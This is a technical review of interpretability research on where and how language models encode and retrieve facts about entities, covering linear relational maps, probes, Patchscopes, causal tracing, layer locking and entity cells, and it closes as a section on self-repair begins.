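When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it has to get from the state s at the end of the name to the state o at the final position, where it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues proposed that, for a given relation, one linear map approximates all of them:

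o ≈ W s + b

The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation, here "plays the instrument", and should work for any musician. They do not come from training on labelled examples. If F is the model's computation from s to o, its behaviour near one example s₀ is approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀), which gives W = J and b = F(s₀) − J s₀

J is the Jacobian of F, the same kind of derivative the J-lens uses. In one dimension, suppose F(s) = 3s + 1 and s₀ = 2. Then F(s₀) = 7, the slope is 3, and b = 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, so a single example recovers the whole line. A real model's computation is nonlinear, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation. The J-lens averages over ordinary text instead.

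The averaged slope was too shallow. For the four relations checked, the output changed between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much from one entity to another as the map predicted. Multiplying W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrected for this.

The model's output matrix then turns the predicted o into a token. Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of new entities for which this token matches the model's own prediction. Their dataset had 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and they kept only the facts that the model got right. On GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 59%. When they set W to zero, so that the map gave the same answer for every entity, the average was still 17%. The map also did poorly when applied to the name's embedding instead of a later state, so it depends on something that the layers add.

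Faithfulness varied widely between relations. For capital cities, it was between 84% and 87% depending on the wording of the prompt, but for people's occupations it was only 41% to 46%. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. Faithfulness tended to be lowest for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

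They also checked whether the map finds directions that affect the model's output. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", they took the final state o′ for a guitarist and worked backwards to the change that the map requires at the name:

Δs = W† (o′ − o)

W† is a low-rank version of the inverse, because a full inverse would amplify noise in directions that W barely uses. Adding Δs to the state at the name made the new answer GPT-J's top prediction in 81% of cases on average, at the best layer for each relation. After one such edit, GPT-J completed "Siri was created by" with "Google" instead of "Apple". The edits worked best for relations where the map was most faithful.

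### The attribute lens and the drop in late layers

Hernandez and colleagues applied the map to every hidden state in a prompt and decoded the results, which made it an "attribute lens". Their example prompt is "Bill Bradley was a", which names a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. In GPT-J, a lens for "plays sport" and a lens for "attended university" both gave high-scoring attributes at his name, although the prompt mentions neither sport nor education. The logit lens gave only guesses about the next token from the same states.

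This is some evidence that several attributes are readable in the same states. But a lens for sports will tend to return some sport for any name, because b biases its output toward sports. The result is more informative when the lens returns different, correct sports for different people.

For "plays the sport of", the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and then its faithfulness fell sharply. Faithfulness for other relations also peaked and then dropped. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a state has to hold information both about the current word and for predicting the next one. They suggest that predicting the next word may take over in later layers, and that the model then erases the attribute. To test this, they removed the words for the relation, leaving a list such as "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi". The sport was now the next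 token after each name, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

This fits their explanation, but there is another one. The map consists of derivatives, so it can only detect information that the remaining layers would pass from the name to the final position. Once attention heads have finished reading the name, changing its state hardly affects the answer, so the Jacobian becomes small and the map stops working, even if the attribute is still in the state. In the list of names and sports, the last token of the name is the final position, so nothing needs to move between positions. The approximation also gets easier with depth because fewer layers remain, and after the last layer s and o are the same vector.

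The drop after layer 17 may therefore mark where the model stops using information from the name tokens, not where it removes information about the sport. A probe trained directly on the states can help separate these explanations because it does not depend on the later layers.

### Trained probes in newer models

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. They used 4,610 real entities in five categories (people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages) and 42 relations. For companies, the relations included industry, headquarters and main founder. The language model Claude compiled the facts and was told to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute.

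For each relation r and each layer they probed, they fitted a linear map from the state at the name to the answer's row in the output matrix, using the loss

1 − cos(W_r s + b_r, D[t])

D[t] is the output row for the first token of the answer. The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors, so training turns the result towards the answer's row, such as the row for "Apple". The probe's answer is the token in the whole vocabulary whose row is most similar to the result. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of the entities and tested it on the other 20%.

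This test is harder than the one in the 2023 study, which mapped the name to the model's final state. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, that study found no linear encoding of the output rows themselves. They attribute their own success to the cosine loss and to having many more examples per relation.

Their main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If the correct answers for three companies rank first, second and fourth, their reciprocal ranks are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the MRR is 1.75 / 3, or 0.58. The average result for companies is also 0.58. The table below averages the appendix figures over the five models.

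| Entities | MRR at the embeddings | MRR at the best layer | Correct answer ranked first at the best layer | Depth of the best layer, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% | 30–100% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% | 75–100% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% | 100% in all five |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% | 25–100% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% | 40–100% |

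The scores at the embeddings are surprisingly high, given that no layer has processed the name yet and the model can't have retrieved anything about the person. But several relations, such as gender and century of birth, have few possible answers, and part of a surname can hint at a language or country. The increase over the embedding score is therefore a better measure of what the layers add. It is about 0.25 for people but only 0.10 for programming languages.

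Ravfogel and colleagues put the best depth at roughly 50–80% of the network. Their table supports this only weakly, because just 4 of its 25 best layers are in that range. Eleven are the last layer, and five are at 40% depth or earlier. In the curves for people, scores rise through the middle layers and then level off, declining slightly at the top in some models. Once scores level off, tiny differences determine which layer is best, so the best layer is weak evidence of where an attribute first becomes readable. Every best layer in the table is also a multiple of four, which suggests that the table covers only every fourth layer.

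To check that Claude's involvement had not distorted the results, they repeated the test on T-REx, a human-curated dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with facts from Wikidata. They used three of the models and kept only facts for which the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. They did much better on the languages a person speaks (85–86%) than on place of birth (30% in Llama-3.2-1B and 35% in Llama-3.1-8B). Overall accuracy peaked at about 75% of depth in all three models, but the best layers for individual relations are all at a quarter, half, three quarters or the full depth, so this peak is probably accurate only to the nearest quarter.

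None of these results shows a sharp drop like the one in GPT-J. The comparison is inexact because the models and facts differ, but it suggests that attributes often stay in the state after the model has stopped reading them from it.

Two details of the setup make the results at each layer harder to interpret. Some prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The century in which [name] was born is the", so the state at the name could already reflect the question. The appendix is also inconsistent about the by-category table. According to one passage, the probes used the last token of the name, but according to the caption, they used an average over the name's tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the two versions gave comparable scores.

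### Entity vectors as sums of attribute vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a theory of why a linear map could find an attribute. In this theory, the vector for an entity is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the MLP only selects the one relevant to the prompt.

Their construction is easiest to follow with three relations: maker, category and related product. The iPhone's vector then has three blocks, one with a code for "Apple", one with a code for "phone" and one with a code for "iPad". (This is the same as adding three vectors that are each zero outside their own block.) Each code is a list of entries that are either +1 or −1. When the prompt asks about relation number j, the MLP transforms each entry v in block k as follows:

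output = [v − 2|k − j|]₊ − [−v − 2|k − j|]₊

The brackets with a plus sign keep a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. In the requested block, k equals j, so the formula reduces to [v]₊ − [−v]₊, which is v. In every other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2, and since v is only +1 or −1, both brackets contain negative numbers and the output is zero. Adding up the blocks leaves the code for "Apple". The MLP in this construction stores no facts about the iPhone, and the same MLP would work for any other entity.

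For N entities and R relations, the construction needs vectors of length 6R log₂N + 1. With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, the length is 6 × 16 × 12 + 1 = 1,153.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts of this kind. With vectors of only 128 numbers, the models memorised every fact for up to 16 relations, so their encoding was denser than the construction's. A separate linear map for each relation recovered the attributes almost perfectly from the embeddings of entities that were not used to fit the map. When the researchers changed one attribute by editing the vector along the corresponding direction, the model's answer changed to match, and its answers to other questions mostly stayed the same.

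The most direct test of the MLP's role was a transfer experiment. The researchers froze the trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated new entity vectors from which the old linear maps would return the new attributes. The frozen MLP produced the correct new attributes with substantial accuracy. An MLP that had memorised the old facts would have failed, so this is strong evidence that it had learned to select attributes in general.

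The mistakes of models that were too small support the same account. With 16 relations and vectors of 48 numbers, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were another attribute of the same entity, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. This is like answering "phone" when asked who makes the iPhone.

For comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues trained models whose entity embeddings stayed fixed at random values. These models could also memorise all the facts, although with 16 relations they needed vectors of 512 numbers. But the linear maps did no better than chance on the embeddings, and the transfer test failed, so the facts had to be in the weights of later parts of the network. Two models can therefore give the same answers even though an attribute is readable at the name in only one of them.

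Training also matters when the embeddings are free to change. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2024) finds that whether memorised facts become extractable depends on the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with natural sentences shows an effect of the training objective. They trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences about the real entities until it could complete 99.4% of a sample correctly. A probe then ranked the right attribute first for 71% of names when it read the embeddings, but only 52% after the layer. They attribute the drop to training at the name's position, which rewards predicting the next word of the sentence, usually not the attribute. This gives some support to the idea that next-token prediction makes attributes less readable. A similar experiment with a tokenizer that gave each entity a single token produced readings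 above 97%.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the mechanism causally only in small models and that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational. Most real names also have several tokens, so they have no embedding of their own. If large models use sums of attribute vectors, some of their layers must compute those sums. This would be consistent with the finding that early MLP sublayers make attributes readable at the name in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

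### Descriptions generated from a transplanted state

A linear decoder can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used the model itself as the decoder instead. They took the state at the end of a name, inserted it at a placeholder "x" in a different prompt, and let the model continue from there.

The second prompt determines whether the output is a description or a single attribute. The prompt for descriptions contained examples such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", followed by the placeholder. Prompts for single attributes included "The largest city in x". The second prompt never mentions the original entity, so anything in the output specific to that entity has to come from the inserted state or from what later layers add to it.

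For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a model with 40 layers, the descriptions changed as follows:

| Layer | What the generated text describes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work |

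The early states seem to represent only "Wales" at first, then the title, and finally the person. "Alexander the Great" similarly went from Great Britain to the Great Depression to Alexander. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article from Google, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general pattern in which the state takes in the words of a name in reverse order.

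Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities. The generated descriptions became more similar to those on Wikipedia over the first five layers, then slowly less similar, and the obscure entities scored much lower throughout. The decline may be an artefact of inserting each state at the same layer it came from. When a late state is inserted, the earlier layers have already processed the "x", and words generated afterwards can attend to those leftover states. Hussein and colleagues avoided this by inserting the states at the first layer. In their examples, the model usually identified the entity before layer 20 of 40.

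The Diana example shows that the state at layer 6 is specific enough to identify her, but not that it already contains her dates and her humanitarian work. As in ordinary activation patching, later layers keep processing the inserted state and can add those facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the state stores everything in the description. Inserting a state at the first layer gives the network even more layers in which to add facts. Patchscopes can therefore show by which layer the model has identified an entity, but the output may include an attribute even when the state comes from a layer well before the one where the model would normally retrieve it.

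This also affects the comparison with probes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested 12 relations in GPT-J, using names in sentences from Wikipedia, and compared Patchscopes with a logistic regression classifier. These four results are averages over all source layers:

| Relation | Classifier | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Category of an object | 66% | 55% |
| Company behind a product | 59% | 63% |
| Currency of a country | 18% | 51% |
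| CEO of a company | 5% | 48% |

Patchscopes did significantly better than the classifier on six of the twelve relations, including currencies and CEOs. The difference for products was not significant. The comparison somewhat favors Patchscopes, because its reading counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any choice of insertion layer, while the classifier had a single guess.

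The classifier is also limited to answers that occurred in its training data, so it is nearly useless for relations in which almost every entity has its own answer. For capital cities, it scored 0%, compared with 62% for Patchscopes. Hernandez and colleagues' linear map agreed with the same model on 84–87% of capitals at its best layer, so a classifier's failure does not show that the state lacks a linear encoding of the attribute.

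Patchscopes did better than the classifier in the early layers and about as well or better in the middle layers. Nearly all the cases where it did worse were in the late layers. It probably did better early on because the rest of the network could still finish retrieving the attribute. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late-layer states shift towards next-token prediction, which makes attributes harder for the model to extract but does not necessarily remove them. The classifier's better results in those layers and the plateau in the newer models both fit this view.

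### Recovering the entity's full name

Patchscopes produces free text, which is difficult to score. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether the model can write out an entity's whole name from the state at the name's last token, a narrower task with a clear right answer. For each layer, they trained one extra input vector, a "task vector", that prompts the model to reproduce the name, and left the model itself unchanged. They call this tool the Entity Lens.

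The tested models came from the Pythia and Phi families and had up to about 7 billion parameters. The best reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and states from the middle layers worked best. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens. Scoring required an exact match, so "New York City" would count as a failure if the original text said "NYC".

Phi-2 reached 64% from the state alone and 93% when the original text was also available for copying, so the last token's state doesn't always contain the full name.

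As a control, Morand and colleagues tested whether a task vector simply extracts the preceding tokens, even when they don't form a name. They trained new task vectors on random three-token sequences, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these. This suggests that the model represents names differently from arbitrary pieces of text. It is evidence that the state identifies the entity, but not that it contains any of the entity's attributes.

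### Why a successful probe does not show use

Like the tuned lens, a trained probe can supply an attribute that the model has not yet retrieved. If the state for a phone contains the fact that it runs iOS but not the name of its maker, a probe could learn to map iOS to Apple and give the right answer for every iPhone. Testing the probe on new products would not reveal this, because the rule works for them too.

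Ravfogel and colleagues' probes have ample capacity to learn such rules. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose states have 4,096 numbers, each probe has about 4.2 million weights, while at most 693 of the dataset's 866 people are available for training.

A standard precaution, which Hernandez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels and check how well it does. If the probe learns those labels too, its success on the real ones is less impressive. But this mainly detects memorisation. When the test entities are all new, their random labels are unpredictable, so the probe will fail the control even if it relies on rules such as the one about iOS on the real task.

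Other comparisons are more useful for entity attributes. Always guessing the most common answer shows how much of the score comes from an uneven dataset, and a probe on the embeddings shows how much comes from the words in the name. One could also predict the maker from the product's other attributes without using the model. If that works nearly as well, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the state contains the maker separately from those attributes. The Jacobian-based map avoids part of the problem because it isn't trained on labels, but its W and b still come from examples of the relation.

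Even if the state contains the attribute, the model's answer may not depend on it. Hernandez and colleagues showed this with 11,891 misleading prompts. A typical one stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked GPT-J to complete the sentence a third time. The true answer (London in this example) was the model's top prediction in only 2% of cases. But the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the country, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

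Edits such as the one that replaced "Apple" with "Google" for Siri test whether the model uses the information, but Hernandez and colleagues found that in GPT-J, editing the state at the name tended to stop working at an earlier layer than decoding it did. They attribute this partly to attention heads in earlier layers, which may already have copied the original information to other positions by the time a late layer's state changes.

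## Patching and ablation at the entity's name

To test whether a model's answer depends on the state at the entity's name, researchers change that state and see whether the answer changes. They have added noise to the name, frozen its state partway through the network, skipped some of the layers that build it, and raised or lowered the activations of single neurons. The results mostly point to the first third of the network, but they seem to conflict on how many parts of it a single fact depends on.

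### Causal tracing

The oldest of these methods is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mainly to GPT-2 XL. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, with three times the usual spread of token embeddings, so that the model lost track of which landmark the prompt named. They then restored the original states one at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

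total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at the last token of the name at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. The states that mattered formed an early site, at the end of the name in the middle layers, and a late site, at the end of the prompt in the last layers. The late site was expected, but the early site was a new discovery.

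To find out which sublayers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP or attention sublayers instead of whole states. Restoring a single sublayer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the end of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. The best MLP window was centred on layer 17, so the well-known peak "at layer 17" is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its best window, around layer 32, recovered about 8 points.

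Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a state depends on the MLP sublayers above it. They restored the state at the name as before, but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the state no longer helped in the lowest layers, but it helped almost as much as before in higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change between lower and higher layers. So by some point in the middle layers, the state at the name can support the answer without further MLP processing.

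From these results they proposed that middle MLP sublayers recall the facts about an entity and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact. Their account already described recall as a sum of contributions from many layers, although people often cite the work for the idea that each fact has a location.

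The evidence for the early site is weaker because the MLP peak nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda replaced the name with another one instead of adding noise to it. Meng and colleagues tested other kinds of noise and found a similar pattern with smaller effects, but those tests do not address this problem. They also found the two sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention played a larger role in the first layers at the name. The layers with the strongest effects varied between models.

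The last token of a name is also not always the most important one for recalling an attribute. For "NTFS", a file system, the MLP outputs at the last letter were decisive for recalling its developer, Microsoft, but for "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows". Similarly, "Electric" contributed little to recalling that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo. Many product names contain a brand, so an experiment that patches only the last token can miss where the model retrieves the maker.

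### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2023) studied how early and middle MLPs might retrieve facts, using the deliberately simple task of predicting whether an athlete with a two-token name plays baseball, basketball or American football. It reduced the task in Pythia 2.8B to the MLP sublayers of layers 2 to 6. The input to these five sublayers is the sum of a vector for the surname and a vector for the first name, which attention has copied over. The output is a direction for each sport. The reduced model still got 86% of athletes right on a filtered dataset.

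Even this small task has a difficulty that a sum of vectors can't solve. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but the model has no reason to assume the same of someone called Michael Duncan. It has to detect the combination of names. A single neuron can do so by computing

max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

which is 1 when both names are present and 0 when only one is. A network that needed a separate neuron for every athlete would soon run out of them, so the team considered a version in which each neuron detects several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. The neurons' outputs would then reinforce one another for the right sport, while their errors averaged out.

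This account's testable predictions mostly failed. If every neuron reads the name directly and writes the facts directly, the five MLPs should not depend on each other. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of MLPs, by replacing what one passes to the other with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2.

The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for everything the model knows about an athlete. They found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, ablated each neuron in the five layers one at a time, and compared the effects across facts. A neuron's effect on one fact generally did not predict its effect on another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year of his NBA draft (1984) and the year of an Olympics he played in (1992), perhaps because both are years.

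For the third test they measured how much a neuron's response to a full name exceeds what its responses to the two parts would predict:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

E is the average activation. For a neuron that detects the combination, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For a neuron that adds one point for each name, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In the median case, the neurons that fed the sport directly to a later attention head themselves created only about 23% of the total excess. Much of the rest had to come from earlier MLPs that had already combined the names. The team warn that this measure involved many subjective choices.

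One neuron did have an understandable role. This neuron, in layer 5, responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links". It worked partly by amplifying information about baseball that earlier layers had already added.

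A probe's accuracy at predicting the sport also improved fairly smoothly through the layers. It started at about 50% on the name's tokens alone, compared with 33% for guessing, and rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5. The Google DeepMind team concluded that they had "mostly failed" to find a full explanation. Their results make it unlikely that a single neuron or layer maps an athlete's name to a sport in Pythia 2.8B, but they don't rule out a full explanation, and three sports are a small sample of what a model knows.

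### Locking the state at the name

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, investigated which layers the name has to pass through before Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can answer. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

They begin with the freezing test for sufficiency, which they call locking. They copy the name's state after some layer into every higher layer, and try this at each layer from the embeddings up. If they lock too early, the model outputs something generic, such as "The". The sufficient layer is the first at which the model still outputs "German", which is layer 9 in the example.

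They then check whether the name needs all the layers below that point. For this they use a second prompt of the same form, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model answers "English". The search has three steps:

1. They feed Angela Merkel's embeddings directly into a higher layer and fill the layers they skip with the states for Bill Gates. They look for the highest layer into which they can jump and still get "German". In the example, jumping to layer 5 fails and jumping to layer 4 works.
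2. They take the output of layer 4 and again jump as far as possible, this time to layer 8.
3. They repeat this until the model still answers "German" when they lock the latest output.

The layers used form a "minimal path," meaning that removing any one of them spoils the answer. This kind of greedy search does not guarantee the shortest possible path.

Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built. They chose prompts with a single-token answer that the model got right. They then searched for an alternative path for each prompt, this time letting it end anywhere in the network.

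| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean steps in the primary path, counting the embeddings as one | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

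The hidden state at the entity's name is usually enough for the model to produce the fact within the first quarter of the network, although for some prompts this was not the case until layer 15 or even 20. Nearly all paths include more than one layer, so no single layer retrieves the fact. The name's embeddings are rarely enough by themselves.

The evidence that paths skip layers is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Llama's paths end at layer 4.61 on average. If the layers are numbered from 0, a path that ended there without skipping any would have 6.61 steps, counting the embeddings. The actual average is 5.91 steps, so Llama's paths skip less than one layer on average, and two thirds skip none. By the same calculation, Qwen3's paths average 7.97 steps out of a possible 9.97, so they skip about two layers. The order of the entity and the relation in the prompt made no strong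 difference, but few prompts put the entity first.

### What a successful lock shows

Locking stops the processing only at Angela Merkel's name. Llama still processes the word "is" through all 32 layers, and the attention heads at that word can keep reading the locked state. After about five layers, the state might therefore contain only enough to identify her rather than "German" itself, with later MLPs at "is" looking up her language.

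Locking also leaves the lower layers untouched, so attention in those layers can still copy something about Angela Merkel to "is". To measure how much this matters, Hochman and colleagues tried four other interventions at the name and counted how often each made the model miss the right answer.

| What the name's position contains | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen3, primary path | Qwen3, alternative path |
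|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal path, then the other entity's states in all higher layers | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| The other entity's states, then the path's final state in all higher layers | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| The path's final state in the path's layers and all higher ones, and the other entity's states elsewhere | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| The path's final state in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

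The first row shows that the state at the name continues to control the answer well past the layer where it becomes sufficient to produce it. Replacing the name's states in the higher layers with those for Bill Gates almost always removes the answer "German".

The second row shows that the final state of the primary path is often not enough by itself. In Llama, it fails to produce the answer in 44.5% of cases when the lower layers contain another entity's states. Later positions may need something from the earlier states, or the states for Bill Gates may pass on misleading information. The intervention in the last row removes the misleading information and the model still often fails, so conflict between the two entities can't explain every failure. But this intervention feeds a finished state to layers that normally receive an unfinished one, and in Qwen3 it does more damage than the other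 entity's states did. All four interventions disrupt the network's normal operation to some degree.

A layer on the path can transform the name's state for the next layer, let attention pass information about the name to later positions, or do both. To separate these two jobs, Hochman and colleagues gave a layer the wrong entity as input but restored its correct output at the name. If the model still gave the original answer, the layer only had to transform the state. In 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen3's, at least one layer also had to pass information on. For alternative paths, the figures were 80.6% and 82.4%.

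This was already true of layer 0 in about 15% of all paths. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, since the model should not have retrieved an attribute by then. The simplest explanation may be that attention copies the name's tokens to the end of the prompt, where later layers can process them. If so, part of the retrieval in these cases happens away from the name.

### Alternative paths and missing names

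Alternative paths exist for about four in five prompts. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen3, joining the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one still produced the right answer. A model can therefore output the same fact with several different arrangements of the layers that process the name.

These figures show what the network can do under intervention, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the model uses the deeper paths in an ordinary run. The depth of these paths also results partly from the search, which jumps as far as it can at every step. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest state from the path instead of with another entity, alternative paths ended even later, at an average of layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen3, but their lengths barely changed. The number of layers a name needs therefore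 seems more stable than which layers they are.

Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to test whether the model first identifies an entity, such as Angela Merkel, and then looks up its attributes. They took the state at the last token of each multi-token name, from every layer on its path, and inserted it at every possible layer of a prompt for a description beginning with the entity's name. They counted a success if any combination of layers made the model output the full name. This happened for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3. For alternative paths, the rates were 9.1% in Llama and 6.6% in Qwen3.

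The model can therefore give the right answer when this decoder cannot recover the name, and it may have retrieved the attribute without identifying the person in a separate step. But the decoder's limitations could also explain the low rates. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' example, Diana became recognisable only at layer 6, and many of the paths in Llama end before that. Morand and colleagues' Entity Lens recovered far more names, though from other models. A state might also identify a person well enough for the model to recall her language without containing the spelling of her name.

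### Entity cells

Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers, but Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that a single neuron can often give access to what a model knows about an entity. They call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", an old idea in neuroscience of a neuron that responds to one particular person.

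To find them, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the end of the name. They expressed each activation a as a standard score, z = (a − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 36. If it varied three times as much between prompts about the same person, it would score only 12. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell for that entity.

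Yona and colleagues did this for 200 popular entities from the question-answering dataset PopQA. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of these entities. The ranking covers all layers, but its score is higher for neurons whose activation varies little with the rest of the prompt, and early states have had fewer layers in which to take in that text. This could favour early layers even if later ones contribute just as much to recall.

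The selection may also be noisy. The published list has neuron numbers up to 18,938 within a layer, which implies more than half a million neurons in the whole model, but the selection used only two prompts per entity, according to the paper's limitations section. If a neuron happened to score 3.00 on one prompt and 3.02 on the other, its standard deviation would be 0.01 and S would be about 900. A high S by itself is therefore weak evidence, and the case for entity cells depends on the interventions.

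For the first intervention, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell, which is in layer 2, by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123. Recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required recall of the target entity to drop substantially and the model to otherwise keep working.

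They describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary. But multiplying a cell's activation by −3 makes it write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, which could push the state away from "Obama" even if the cell isn't necessary. Setting the activation to zero would be a fairer test, because it removes the cell's contribution without adding anything.

The second intervention is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the state at "X" to the average over many entities and then activated the cell for one of them. They used only the 109 of 262 cases in which the right answer had been among the model's top five tokens with the real name in the question. Activating the matching cell brought the answer back into the top five in 63.3% of these cases, compared with 1.8% when they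 activated another entity's cell or none. One cell was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and several cells were enough for 42.

The researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, from values up to 200 times the usual difference from the average. They acknowledge that this makes the success rate look better than a fixed strength would. But this choice does not easily explain the contrast with the wrong cells, since simply disrupting the state should not make the model name the right spouse.

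Most misspelled or rephrased versions of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that the cells respond to the entity and not just to a string of letters. But in the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also share a cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In these cases the cell may be responding mainly to the last word of the name. The cell shared by Madrid and the club passed the ablation test for both, although a city and a football club have very different attributes.

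The effects were weaker in other models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, which is unsurprising for a model with nearly the same weights. In Qwen3-8B the cells were still mostly in early layers, but the causal evidence was weaker. Outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were spread over more layers and tended to be deeper, and far fewer passed the tests:

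| Model | Cells that passed the ablation test, out of 200 | Of these, entities for which injection worked |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

These are also all popular entities, with which a model has had more practice than with most of the things it can name.

### Self-repair

Backups can also hide the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much later layers compensate in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

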